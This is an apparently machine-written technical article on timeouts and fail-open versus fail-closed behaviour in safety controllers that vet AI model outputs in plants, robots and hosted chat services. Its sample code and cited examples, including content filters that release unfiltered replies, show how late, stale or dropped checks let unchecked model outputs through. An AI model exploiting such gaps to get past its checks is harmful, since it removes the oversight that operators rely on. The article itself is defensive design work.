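# Timeouts and Fallback Behaviour in Real-Time Safety Controllers

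## What a safety controller does and what a time limit is for

A safety controller is the part of a control system that decides whether a command may pass from the program that issued it to the device that would carry it out, such as a valve, motor or brake. Chemical plants, aircraft and industrial robots all have safety controllers, which have become more important since some operators began to let machine-learning models set valves directly. Each check usually takes too little time to matter, but occasionally a rule runs longer than expected while a reaction keeps heating or a robot keeps moving. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what happens to a command whose check has not finished.

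### From proposal to actuator

A control program or an AI model reads the measurements and proposes a command. The safety controller then checks the command against one or more rules. If the command passes every rule, the controller approves it and forwards it to the actuator, the device that moves the valve or turns the motor. Each approval covers a single command and expires after a limited time, because a valve position that suited the plant a minute ago may not suit it now.

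*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes such a path at Google. Every five minutes, a cloud-based AI reads thousands of sensors in a data centre's cooling system. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the one predicted to use the least energy while satisfying a list of safety constraints. It sends these actions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out. This local check can catch bad commands caused by a mistake in the cloud software or a garbled message.

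The next example is a smaller plant, a chemical reactor, which is invented along with all its numbers. The reaction gives off heat, and coolant flowing through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. Once a second, a model proposes a position for the coolant valve, from 0 per cent (shut) to 100 per cent (fully open), to hold the temperature steady with as little coolant as possible. Three rules check each proposal. The first simulates the next few minutes and rejects the proposal if the temperature would pass its limit, the second does the same for pressure, and the third rejects any step of more than ten percentage points. If the valve is at 40 per cent and the model proposes 35, the proposal normally passes all three rules within a fifth of a second, the valve moves to 35, and the next proposal comes in. But the two simulations can take longer, because they need more steps in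 some states of the reactor than in others.

The closest published example to the illustrative reactor is a simulation in *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), in which a large language model responds to faults in a stirred-tank reactor, such as a cooling valve stuck near its closed position. The model proposes setpoints (target values) for temperature, liquid level and inflow, and ordinary control loops act on them. Fixed rules first check each proposal against operating limits, permitted actuator speeds and interlocks (automatic locks against dangerous combinations of actions). If no acceptable plan is found within a bounded time, a safety fallback takes over. A single call to the model took 2.1 or 2.7 seconds on average, depending on which of two small OpenAI models was used, and Vyas and colleagues rule out processes with hard real-time constraints. The illustrative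 reactor requires one proposal per second, so it needs something faster, such as a compact network trained for that one valve.

### Why the check must not depend on the model

A model can be confident and wrong, and its confidence then tells the plant nothing. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review by the founder of the company STATE16, works this through for a warehouse robot that travels at 1.2 metres per second. The robot reacts after 0.25 seconds, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres, so its stopping distance is

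1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres.

If a pallet blocks the view and only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the controller must block the command, however plausible the planner rated the route. The first term of the sum also increases with reaction time. Doubling the reaction time to half a second raises the stopping distance to 1.25 metres, even with the same speed and brakes.

An AI's confidence in its actions is still useful as one safeguard among several. Google's system discards actions in which the AI has low confidence, but it also uses the local verification and six other mechanisms. Problems arise when the final decision rests on the AI's own estimate.

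The reactor simulation gives some idea of what separate rules can catch. With the cooling valve stuck, the weaker of the two models succeeded in only four runs out of ten. Most of the failures occurred because it used up its five permitted retries without producing a proposal that passed. Vyas and colleagues count a run that ends in the fallback as a failure, which is reasonable because they are testing whether the model can rescue the plant. For a safety controller, the same run is closer to a success, since the bad proposals never reached the valves. Ten simulated runs per fault are weak evidence about rates, but they show the mechanism working.

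In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a position paper that reports no trial, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue against making a large general-purpose model the trusted core of a physical system, because nobody can specify or analyse its behaviour completely. They would have something else check the model's outputs wherever correctness can be defined formally. At run time they rely on an arrangement called Simplex, in which a capable learned controller runs the system while a monitor watches it, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if the monitor finds a violation.

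CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. It also warns that AI systems may not meet the plants' strict timing requirements. It recommends failsafes that revert to conventional automation or manual control, and advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. In the reactor, no human can review every proposal at one command per second, so the automatic check has to do most of the reviewing that the guidance would assign to a person.

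In March 2023, Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials announced that a reinforcement-learning controller, which is trained by trial and reward, would stay in use at an ENEOS chemical plant after running a distillation column for almost a year (Yokogawa, 2023). According to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global, the controller has now run for more than four years within rule-based limits, with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks active. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS. The record is encouraging, but it comes from the companies themselves. Neither the ENEOS article nor Google's account gives figures for how often a check refused a command or finished late.

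A check that runs in separate code is still not fully independent if it relies on the same measurements as the model. If the model and the rules read the same faulty thermometer, both will accept a command that overheats the reactor. Or's robot has this problem when its map is out of date, because the low-level controller treats the old map as valid and accepts the speed command. The check needs its own evidence about the state of the plant, or at least a test of whether the shared measurements are fresh and believable.

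### The terms for time

The execution time of a rule is the processor time it uses. It varies from run to run because different inputs make the program follow different branches, and because on a modern processor the same instruction can take much longer in one hardware state than in another.

The worst-case execution time is an upper bound on the execution time over all permitted inputs and hardware states. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues complain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that the literature often confuses the true longest time with estimates of it. The true value usually can't be found, because there are too many combinations of input and hardware state to try. Engineers can calculate a bound that is safely above it, or they can measure many runs and take the slowest. The slowest measured time is generally below the true value, so a run in the plant may one day exceed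 it. Measurement was still the common method in most of industry when Wilhelm and colleagues wrote their survey.

Response time is the elapsed time from request to result, including waiting and communication. It matters more to the valve than execution time does, and it can be a good deal longer, because more urgent tasks on the same processor interrupt the check. Puaut (2017) gives the standard formula for the worst case:

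R = C + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

C is the worst-case execution time of the check, and each more urgent task j takes up to Cⱼ of processor time once every Tⱼ. The half-brackets round up to a whole number. R appears on both sides because a longer check is interrupted more times, so the calculation starts with R = C and repeats until R stops changing. Suppose the reactor's check needs at most 120 milliseconds, and a communication task takes 20 milliseconds out of every 100. The first pass gives 120 + 2 × 20 = 160, and a second pass gives 160 again. The messages, one in each direction, add 20 milliseconds each, so the response time is 200 milliseconds, two thirds more than the check's execution time.

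A deadline is the latest moment at which a result must arrive. Missing a hard deadline counts as a system failure. For example, an anti-lock brake controller that reacts too late leaves the wheel locked. With a soft deadline, a late result loses some of its value, as when a late frame makes a live video stutter. The reactor has both kinds. A proposal to save a little coolant has a soft deadline, because the plant only wastes that coolant if the proposal is late. If the temperature is climbing, the deadline is hard, because the valve has to be in a suitable position before the reaction runs away. The time available depends on the process safety time, which is the time from a dangerous failure to the harmful event if nothing intervenes.

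The time limit, or timeout, is how long the controller waits for a check before acting without its result. A check that has not finished by then is an overrun. The plant determines the deadline, and the designer must choose a time limit short enough to leave time for whatever comes next. If the limit is L and the fallback (what the system does in place of the command it could not check) needs time F to take effect, the valve reaches a known position no later than L + F after the request. This holds however long the check would have run, provided the timer and the fallback both work.

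A time limit is needed even when the rules are well written, mainly because the check may still take longer than expected. No method can find an upper bound on the running time of every program, since it would also solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Real-time programmers avoid this difficulty by capping loops and recursion. But someone can forget a cap, and the 120 milliseconds in the example may come from a measurement that missed the worst input. The time limit keeps either mistake from delaying the valve indefinitely.

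A watchdog covers the case where the safety controller itself hangs and fails to enforce the limit. It is a timer that forces a set response unless the program it supervises resets it in time. Types of watchdog differ mainly in what they can detect. The response should put the plant or machine in a safe state, where the hazard is controlled. For a robot, that often means standing still, but switching everything off may leave a hot reactor unsafe, because the reaction keeps producing heat after the coolant has stopped.

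### Blocking, failing closed and failing open

A controller can treat an unfinished check in three ways. It can block, keeping the command waiting until the check finishes, however long that takes. It can fail closed, refusing the unchecked command at the time limit and starting the fallback. Or it can fail open, letting the unchecked command through at the time limit. Usage varies between authors. In Or's scheme, "block" is one of the decisions a finished check can return, alongside authorising or modifying the command.

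Process engineers use "fail open" and "fail closed" differently, to describe on a plant drawing where a valve goes after it loses its compressed air or electric power. AIChE's *Can a Fail-Open Valve Fail Closed?* (2020), a safety bulletin for plant staff, explains this usage. A third type of valve stays in its last position.

| | Fails open | Fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Valve, on losing air or power | Opens, so fluid flows | Shuts, so flow stops |
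| Safety controller, at the time limit | Lets the unchecked command through | Refuses the unchecked command and starts the fallback |

The two meanings can require opposite valve movements. If the check on the 35 per cent proposal overruns and the reactor's controller fails closed, it refuses the proposal, and its fallback may well open the coolant valve fully. If the controller fails open instead, the valve moves to 35 per cent, which is closer to shut. Given only the requirement "the cooling system shall fail open", the programmer and the valve supplier could therefore build parts that behave in opposite ways.

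Labelling a valve "fail-open" does not guarantee that it will open when needed. AIChE describes an incident at a batch reactor whose chilled-water valve was designed to open on loss of air. Air and power were both available, but the mechanical linkage between the valve's actuator and its positioner had broken. The valve stayed shut while the control screen showed a fully open signal, and the right command from a safety controller would not have opened it either. The temperature rose, and the operator spent seven minutes on the problem without opening the emergency cooling bypass. The emergency shutdown system then dumped the batch into a containment pit, with a release to the environment but no injuries.

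If a controller stops sending commands while it waits, the valve it controls may move, depending on how the supplier configured it. *A Process Incident Caused by Different Fail-Safe Positions for a Control Valve* describes a valve that went to one position when it lost its control signal and to another when it lost its air supply.

In the reactor example, a second has passed and the check on the 35 per cent proposal is still running. The valve is still at 40 per cent, the last approved setting, and the next proposal has arrived. Leaving the valve there is also a choice, and a flow that held the temperature a moment ago may not hold it now. What should the valve do when the check has not finished?

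## How an unfinished check lets a model's output through

If the designer has not decided what the valve does when a check is late, the outcome depends on timers elsewhere in the system. The check may have no time limit, but the components around it usually do. The program that calls the check uses a communication library with a default timeout, a gateway between two networks closes connections that are idle for too long, and the valve's own electronics react when the control signal disappears. The first timer to expire determines where the valve goes, and it may have been set long before anyone added a check.

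Suppose the valve's electronics wait two seconds for a new message and then open the valve fully, while the library times out after five seconds and the gateway after sixty. When the check on the 35 per cent proposal hangs, the valve opens after two seconds and the reactor stays cool. A year later, a technician raises the two seconds to ten because short network faults keep opening the valve and wasting coolant. The library now times out first and returns an error to the calling program, so the valve's position depends on the program's error handler. If the handler forwards the command, the same hanging check now leads to the valve moving to 35 per cent, even though nobody has changed the safety controller.

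Or has a term for this kind of outcome, a silent failure: the system keeps running normally although it has authorised an action that it should not have. In a slightly simplified notation, the definition is

F = 1 if the decision is "authorise" and (M = 0 or V = 0).

M is 1 if the action is acceptable in the true state of the plant, and V is 1 if the evidence is sufficient to commit to the action. An unfinished check leaves V at 0, so releasing the command is a silent failure even if the 35 per cent command turns out to be harmless. This strictness is useful because the controller never sees the true state of the plant and so can't calculate M, but it can always detect whether a check has finished. Counting harmless releases as failures also reveals a way past the check before a harmful command gets through. Or's formula assumes an explicit decision to authorise, but a default that forwards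 the command has the same effect on the valve and should count as authorisation too.

### The command runs in parallel with its check

Some designers start the check and send the command at the same moment, so that the check adds no delay:

```
on proposal p:
    start check(p) in the background
    send p to the valve
    when the check answers:
        if the answer is "refused":
            send the last approved position to the valve
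```

This works tolerably well when the check takes a fifth of a second. A large control valve needs seconds to travel, so the refusal reverses a movement that has hardly begun, and tests at normal speed raise no concern. A slower check can let several commands through before the first refusal. Suppose the model proposes 35, 30, 25 and 20 per cent in four successive seconds, and the first check takes 3.5 seconds. All four commands will have gone to the valve before the refusal of 35 arrives. The simulations are also likely to be slowest when the temperature is changing fast, because they then have to advance in smaller steps, so the longest delays may come when the reactor is closest to danger.

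Providers of hosted language models offer this arrangement as an option. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a help page for its Azure OpenAI service, described an "Asynchronous Filter" in October 2024. By default, the service held back each piece of a reply until the filter had passed it. With the asynchronous filter, it sent every token (a word or part of a word) immediately and filtered it afterwards. Microsoft guaranteed a signal within about 1,000 characters of any violation and warned that users might see harmful text in the meantime. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar mode in Amazon Bedrock, which sends pieces of the reply while the scan is still running and blocks only the later pieces once it finds a problem. This mode can't mask sensitive information, presumably because the text may already have reached the user.

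In one of the sample logs that Microsoft published, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the words stream out with no filter results attached. A later message marks characters 65 to 1,056 as safe in the categories of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The next message covers the same characters, reports protected material and ends the stream, after nearly a thousand characters have gone out. In another sample, the reply passes, but the last filter result arrives after the message that marks the reply as complete. A program that stops reading at the completion message never receives the filter result for the end of the text.

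A log from the reactor would look just as orderly. Every command would have an entry, nearly all of them marked "passed", and a reader would have to compare timestamps to see that a command went out before its check finished. If a check never finished, its result would be missing, but the log would record no error. Microsoft suggested that customers redact text that the filter flags late, but a plant has no equivalent remedy for heat that has already built up.

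### The caller treats no answer as no objection

A program can also wait for the check and still release the command, if it assumes from the start that there is no objection:

```
on proposal p:
    objection = false
    try:
        answer = check(p), waiting at most 0.5 s
        if answer is "refused":
            objection = true
    on timeout or error:
        write "check unavailable" to the log
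    if not objection:
        send p to the valve
```

Only a refusal sets `objection` to true. After a timeout, the program logs a warning and reaches the last test with `objection` still false, so the valve moves to 35 per cent. The programmer may never have meant the controller to fail open. In some languages, it fails open even without an error handler, because an empty answer counts as false and does not trigger the test for a refusal. The logged warning looks like the warnings for any brief network fault, and the next line shows a command going out as usual.

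Microsoft's content filter behaves like this by design. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, as it stood in April 2026, if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering". The response has HTTP status 200, the web's ordinary code for success. The possible outcomes for a request that is not streamed look like this to the calling program:

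| What happened | HTTP status | Reason given for the end of the reply | Filter details |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply passed | 200 | `stop` or `length` | None |
| The filter refused the reply | 200 | `content_filter` | None in the example |
| The filter refused the prompt | 400 | No reply | Error code `content_filter` |
| The filter did not run on the reply | 200 | `length` in the example | Error code `content_filter_error` |

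A reply that passed the filter and a reply that went unfiltered differ only in the last column, which is empty for a pass. A client program therefore treats the two alike if it doesn't check for the error or checks in the wrong place. In April 2026 the error was in an object named `content_filter_results`, but a November 2025 version of Microsoft's documentation called it `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". The change may only correct a typing error, but a client written from the wrong version would search for a field that does not exist, find no error and treat the reply as filtered.

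The filter mainly detects hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so it would not catch a bad valve position even when it works. Microsoft gives no figure for how often it fails to run. An occasional unfiltered reply may be acceptable in a chat service if it keeps the service available. But an engineer who connects a hosted model to a plant needs to know that the provider has chosen to fail open, and that the client has to check for the error, as Microsoft recommends.

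### An old approval still stands

In this version the program does require an approval, but it does not record which command the approval was for:

```
when a check answers "passed":
    approved = true
when a check answers "refused":
    approved = false
every second:
    if approved:
        send the newest proposal to the valve
```

The model outputs 40 per cent, the check passes it, and `approved` becomes true. A second later the model outputs 35, but this time the check overruns. `approved` stays true, so the program sends 35 even though the check only passed 40. It would also send 20 or 0, until a check finished and rejected the output.

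A late result can do the same damage. If the check on 35 passes after 1.3 seconds, the newest proposal may already be 25. The program has no way to match the result to a proposal, so it releases 25.

The log then contains regular approvals and commands at nearly the same times, so an assessor comparing them sees nothing wrong unless each approval includes the identifier of the command it was issued for. The fault can also stay hidden for years because successive proposals usually differ very little, so an approval for one would mostly have been right for the next.

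Or's proposal is to record each decision as an "authorization event" containing the observations, the proposed action, the estimated state of the plant, the constraints in force, the evidence, the decision and any fallback. If the controller accepts an approval only for the action in that approval's record, the approval can't be used for another command.

Or's framework also suggests a way to calculate when an approval should expire. The controller tests the action against every state the plant might be in, given the uncertainty of the measurements, and authorises it only if the worst case still satisfies every constraint:

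q(a) = max cₖ(a, s) ≤ 0, over all possible states s and all constraints k.

Each constraint cₖ is violated when its value exceeds zero. As a measurement gets older, the set of possible states grows, and eventually the worst-case value rises above zero. Suppose that in the simulation for 40 per cent, the reactor stays at least 1 degree below its temperature limit. Since the measurement, the temperature may have drifted by up to 0.1 degrees per second, and each degree of drift raises the predicted peak by 2 degrees. The margin runs out after 1 / (0.1 × 2) = 5 seconds, so the approval should expire by then.

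Chat applications have a related weakness. The AI in Testing Daily podcast episode *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026) warns that a conversation can pass the check on its opening message and turn risky later. An application that checks only the opening message in effect approves everything that follows.

### The check stalls the control loop

Many machines run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer whose program repeats a cycle of reading inputs, doing calculations and setting outputs. If the check is a step in this cycle and does not finish, the controller stops reading inputs and every output keeps its last value. A motor drive, for example, keeps running after the machine has reached its limit switch, because the program no longer reads the switch.

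In this case, the 35 per cent proposal would not reach the reactor valve. The valve would stay at 40 per cent for as long as the simulation ran, although the check had approved that position for a few seconds at most. If the same cycle also handled the temperature alarm and the emergency cooling, neither would respond until the simulation finished, even though they have nothing to do with the model.

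Programmers who come from desktop software are especially likely to make this mistake. On a PC, a program can show an input box and check the keyboard repeatedly until the user types a value, however long that takes. The same loop in a PLC freezes the machine. Some programming tools warn about backward jumps, which can create such a loop by accident. But a simulation that needs ten thousand steps instead of the usual thousand contains no error for the tool to detect. Large computer networks have the same weakness. In 2019, one slow filtering rule used up the processors at the internet company Cloudflare.

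When a controller stalls, its log has a gap because the program that writes the entries is also stuck. A trend display can hide the gap by drawing a straight line between the values on either side, which makes a frozen temperature reading look like a steady temperature. The stall can also go undetected at the valve. If a network card with its own processor keeps repeating the last position in new messages, the valve's electronics receive a signal that looks healthy, and their two-second timer never expires.

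The usual protection is a watchdog that stops the controller and disconnects its outputs when a cycle takes too long. This stops the motor at the limit switch, but it is safe in the reactor only if the coolant valve still lets through enough coolant for a hot vessel when it loses its signal.

### An overloaded server drops checks

A check that runs on a shared server may return no answer because the server has discarded the request. An overloaded server may reject new requests when its queue is full, cancel requests that have waited too long, or clear memory that a check still needs. Some security products deliberately skip slow work. Cisco firewalls, for example, can suspend a rule that repeatedly takes too long. Whether the command is carried out then depends on how the caller treats a missing answer.

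In a November 2026 load test of a language-model server with 64 simultaneous users, the standard memory clean-up dropped 18.38 per cent of the safety checks, according to AI in Testing Daily. With protected memory, the server produced 59.95 million tokens over six hours and missed no checks. The test was part of Project Iris, a joint effort by the AI company Reflection AI and the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. The project also provides 1,500 human-written test conversations and treats checks on users' prompts separately from checks on the model's replies.

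At one proposal per second, a loss of 18.38 per cent would leave about 660 commands an hour without a check. The percentage will not carry over to an industrial controller, and it is unclear from the podcast's second-hand account whether users received the replies whose checks were lost. The contrast between the two runs matters more for a designer, because an administrator could easily change how a server manages its memory, to save money or serve more users, without knowing that a safety check depends on it.

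Unfinished checks can make the monitoring figures look better. Suppose the reactor's server receives 3,600 proposals in an hour, completes 2,940 checks and refuses 29 proposals. Its dashboard shows a refusal rate of 1 per cent and short response times, because it calculates both from completed checks only, and the slowest checks may be among those that did not finish. If the server logs only completed checks, the other 660 leave no trace in the log. To find them, an engineer has to compare the number of commands released with the number of checks passed. If 3,571 commands went to the valve and only 2,911 checks passed, 660 commands went out unchecked.

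### Three results instead of two

The faulty programs above have no way to represent a check that has produced no answer. The repair is to give every check three possible results (passed, refused and not checked) and to let only "passed" release the command:

```
on proposal p:
    result = "not checked"
    start check(p) in a separate task
    wait for its answer, at most L
    if an answer arrived and its identifier matches p:
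        result = the answer

    if result is "passed" and the approval has not expired:
        send p to the valve
    else if result is "refused":
        discard p and keep the last approved position
    else:
        start the fallback
    write p, the result and all times to the log
```

The result starts as "not checked", so the program needs no special code to withhold the command after a timeout, a crash or a lost message. The final `else` also catches unforeseen cases, such as a misspelt result, and approvals that expired in transit. The identifier prevents a late answer from releasing a newer proposal. After a refusal, the valve can stay where it is only while the approval for that position is valid. If refusals continue after that approval expires, the fallback has to start here too.

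Running the check in a separate task prevents a stall only if the task can't hold up the rest of the program. On a single processor, a check with a higher priority than the control loop can keep both the loop and the timer from running. The check should therefore have a lower priority or its own processor, and the loop must keep reading its inputs until the check finishes.

The reactor's controller may authorise an action only if every rule in the check passes it. If any rule refuses the proposal, the result is "refused", and the controller need not wait for the others. If all three rules pass it, the result is "passed". Otherwise the result is "not checked", for instance when the temperature and step-size rules have passed the proposal but the pressure simulation is still running. The program must compare the answers with a fixed list of required rules. If it only tests whether all the answers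 received so far are passes, it can approve a command before any rule has finished, because in Python and many other languages this test returns "true" for an empty list.

The same principle applies to an outside service. A client for Microsoft's filter can record a status of 400 or a finish reason of `content_filter` as "refused", and the error object, under either of its names, as "not checked". An empty response is harder to classify because it may mean that the text passed or that a field is missing. The streaming samples that Microsoft published in 2024 contain explicit results, with `"filtered": false` for each category. Where a service provides such results, the client should require them before treating a reply as passed.

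A designer could keep two results and count an overrun as a refusal. This would be just as safe for that command, since neither a refusal nor an overrun releases it. But engineers reading the log would see bad proposals from the model when the real problem is a slow check, and they might spend weeks retraining the model. Refusals and overruns should also be handled differently. After a refusal, the model can try again, as the language model in the simulation by Vyas and colleagues could do up to five times. After an overrun, another attempt adds work for a check that is already late.

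Larger systems may need more than three results, such as modifying a command or escalating the decision to a person, which Or also allows. A modified command is best treated as a new proposal with its own identifier and approval, because the original check covered a different valve position.

None of this helps if a command can reach the valve by another path, such as a maintenance program that writes directly to the output or an old error handler that still forwards the proposal. Where the equipment allows it, the component nearest the valve should verify the identifier and expiry time and reject any command without a valid approval. Manual and emergency controls then need their own authorised path, so that an operator can still open the valve when the checks are unavailable.

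## Setting the time limit

The repaired program waits at most L for a check. If L is shorter than the check normally takes, the controller routinely refuses good commands. If L is too long, the fallback starts too late to help. The reactor's check normally answers within 0.2 seconds, so L has to be more than that. The upper bound depends on how fast the vessel heats up. It makes sense to work out this bound first, because an engineer can rewrite a slow rule but can do little about the heating rate.

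### The time the process allows

Process engineers start from the process safety time. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, this time begins with a failure "in the process or the basic process control system". The safety function, which consists of a sensor, a logic solver (the computer that makes the decision) and a final element, usually a valve, must act within this time. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, quotes the definition but finds the process safety time of little use for design by itself, and prefers the part that begins when the measurement reaches the trip point, the value at which the safety function acts.

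Ed Marszal, who sits on the IEC 61511 committee, illustrated the difficulty on the Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast in January 2025 with the example of a reactor whose coolant pump fails. The coolant keeps moving for a while before heat builds up and the temperature leaves its normal range, and the temperature then takes more time to reach the trip point. The thermowell, a metal sleeve that protects the thermometer, also has to warm up. These delays may last minutes, but the safety function can't use that time. The committee therefore planned a new term, maximum equipment response time, for the time between the sensor reaching the trip point and the vessel rupturing. The published standard still didn't include the term in February 2026, when IEC (2026) was selling the 2016 text with its 2017 amendment.

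Engineers use the old term "process safety time" for different intervals. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) explicitly measures it from the trip point, while *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) measures it from the alarm setting. An assessor who finds "process safety time: 10 s" in a specification should ask which starting point was used.

Akintoye and Harrow first estimate the time with a simple division:

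time = (value at which the hazard occurs − starting value) / rate of change.

For the illustrative reactor, suppose that the rules keep the temperature at or below 90 °C and that nothing can stop the reaction above 110 °C. A drop in coolant pressure then makes the contents heat up at 1.08 degrees per second, though fully opening the valve would still restore enough flow. The division gives 20 / 1.08 = 18.5 seconds. But reactions speed up as they get hotter, and if the heating rate doubles with every ten degrees, the temperature rises by the same 20 degrees in about 10 seconds. Akintoye and Harrow therefore follow the division with a dynamic simulation of the plant, which can represent such behaviour. The reactor's budget uses the 10-second estimate.

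### The reactor's time budget

The designer allows the whole chain, from sensor to valve, half of the ten seconds. Three of the four items are outside the check's control:

| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| The sensor registers the change | 0.5 s |
| The controller waits for the next check to start | 1.0 s |
| The check finishes or reaches its time limit | 0.5 s |
| The valve travels to its fallback position | 3.0 s |
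| Total | 5.0 s |

The time limit can therefore be at most 5 − 0.5 − 1 − 3 = 0.5 seconds. The calculation includes a one-second wait because proposals arrive once a second, and a change that reaches the controller just after a check has read its inputs has to wait for the next check. The valve's three seconds must cover the full movement to the fallback position from the most closed position the rules allow, not just the five-point step of a normal command. The calculation also assumes that the reactor is still in its recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can bring it back to safety.

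Real equipment may be too slow for these numbers. Marszal estimates about one second of travel per inch of valve size, so three seconds is only enough for a small valve. The sensor is a bigger problem. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine that published Gould's article, lists typical response times of 5 to 40 seconds for a thermowell. Even the fastest would use up the entire budget before the check began, and no software improvement could make up for that. The reactor needs an exposed temperature sensor or a faster measurement such as pressure.

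Marszal also objects to specifying one response time for the whole chain, because the people who build each part need their own figure. His company's general specification splits ten seconds into one for the sensor, one for the logic solver and eight for the valve. Likewise, the programmer of the reactor's check should be given a limit of 0.5 seconds, including communication, because they could not work out the check's share from a total of five seconds.

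Dearden confirms that engineers commonly cite half the process safety time as a rule of thumb, but he calls it somewhat arbitrary. Marszal rejects it and asks only that the function respond in less than the time available. The standards similarly require only that the response time not exceed the process safety time, according to IET's webinar for engineers, *SIF Response Time Calculations* (2026).

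Dearden explains that the margin leaves room for valves to stick and sensors to foul as they age. A chain that uses half the available time when new can slow by 7 per cent a year, compounded, and still be fast enough after ten years. He suggests assuming 2 per cent a year for valves and sensors in clean service, and 7 per cent where deposits are likely and nobody has better data. The reactor's sensor and valve together take 3.5 seconds when new. After ten years they would take 4.3 seconds at the lower rate and 7.0 at the higher one, bringing the whole chain to 5.8 or 8.5 seconds, both under ten seconds.

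This result depends on when the clock starts. If three of the ten seconds pass before the sensor can tell the failure from normal variation, seven remain. If the valve slows by 7 per cent a year, the chain becomes too slow in its seventh year, so the plant would have to overhaul the valve before then. Half is a sensible default for the reactor, but the specification should record what the margin is for. Software does not foul the way a valve does, but a check gets slower with each added rule, which can also use up the margin.

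### Vehicles and people near machines

Car makers use the fault-tolerant time interval. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, defines it as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event (cited in Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, 2024). The chip maker Texas Instruments describes it as similar to the process safety time. The budget also has the same form, since the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach the safe state must be less than the interval (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024). A safety controller's time limit is part of the detection time, because an overrun counts as detected only when the limit expires.

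A vehicle has no equivalent of the vessel's bursting pressure, so the end of the interval is hard to define. Jones and colleagues report that engineers can record the moment of the fault exactly but judge the onset of the hazardous event subjectively. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from distances, speeds and road conditions, with a threshold that marks the onset. The designer also largely decides how to divide the interval among the components. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 calls for this division but offers very little guidance on it.

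Around industrial machines, time turns into distance. If a person walks through a light curtain towards a robot, the robot must stop before the person reaches it. ISO 13855 gives the required separation distance between the curtain and the danger zone. Many engineers know the formula as S = K × T + C, but the edition of November 2024 replaced it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new one:

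S = (K × T) + DDS + Z.

K is the speed of approach, 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching arm. T is the overall response time, which ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines as the time from the actuation of the sensor to the intended reduction in risk, normally the moment the machine has stopped. DDS, which replaces the old C, is the distance a hand or other body part can travel past the safeguard before the safeguard responds. Z covers uncertainties such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

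An extra 100 milliseconds in T adds 160 millimetres at walking speed and 200 millimetres for a reaching arm. A half-second limit like the reactor's would add 800 millimetres at walking speed, and many factory floors do not have that much space to spare. This is a good reason to let the light curtain stop the robot directly, without waiting for the slower check of the robot's planned movements.

### Estimating how long the check takes

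The lower end of the range depends on how long the check takes to run. Static analysis calculates an upper bound on this time from the program code and a model of the processor, without running the program. If both are right, no run will exceed the bound. However, the model may omit something, such as another processor core competing for the same memory. *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (Toba, Yano and Azumi, 2025) describes the traditional method as extremely difficult on processors with many cores. The bound can also be far too high to use.

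*Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* (Takano, 2026) gives an upper bound on the work done by a program that locates a self-driving vehicle by fitting a laser scan to a map. The program does this ten times a second, so it has 100 milliseconds for each fit. Multiplying the permitted maxima gives up to 25.9 billion visits to entries in the map's search tree, which would take 26 seconds even at a billionth of a second per visit. Real scans require far less work because the maxima do not all occur together.

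Measurement, by contrast, can miss the slowest runs because it covers only the inputs that someone tried. Takano replayed 22,416 recorded scans, and no point in them had more than 10 neighbouring map cells to compare. Scans built to stress the program reached the permitted maximum of 64. Across these artificial inputs, the fastest typical time was 7.7 milliseconds and the slowest single run took 988.2 milliseconds, nearly 130 times as long and almost ten times the period. Replaying ordinary drives would not have revealed that run, but it doesn't predict timing for a car on the road, because some of the stress inputs also used unusual settings.

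Pilz describes measuring a new machine's response time ten times and taking the highest value. Ten measurements may be enough for a brake, which stops in much the same way each time. But a simulation's run time can depend on the state of the reactor, so ten runs during one quiet period give almost no information about how long the slowest run could take.

Hybrid methods combine the two, for example by measuring short pieces of the program and using its structure to find the slowest path through them. They can still miss a slow case within a piece. Probabilistic methods estimate how often a run will exceed a given time, instead of looking for a single maximum. According to *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025), they are much less pessimistic but depend on careful assumptions about the hardware and execution conditions.

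One family of probabilistic methods, extreme value theory, fits a curve to the slowest measurements and extends it. The engineer has to decide where the slow tail begins, and Toba and colleagues point out that no definitive rule exists for this choice. They start instead from Markov's inequality, which needs no such decision:

P(X ≥ b) ≤ E(Xᵏ) / bᵏ.

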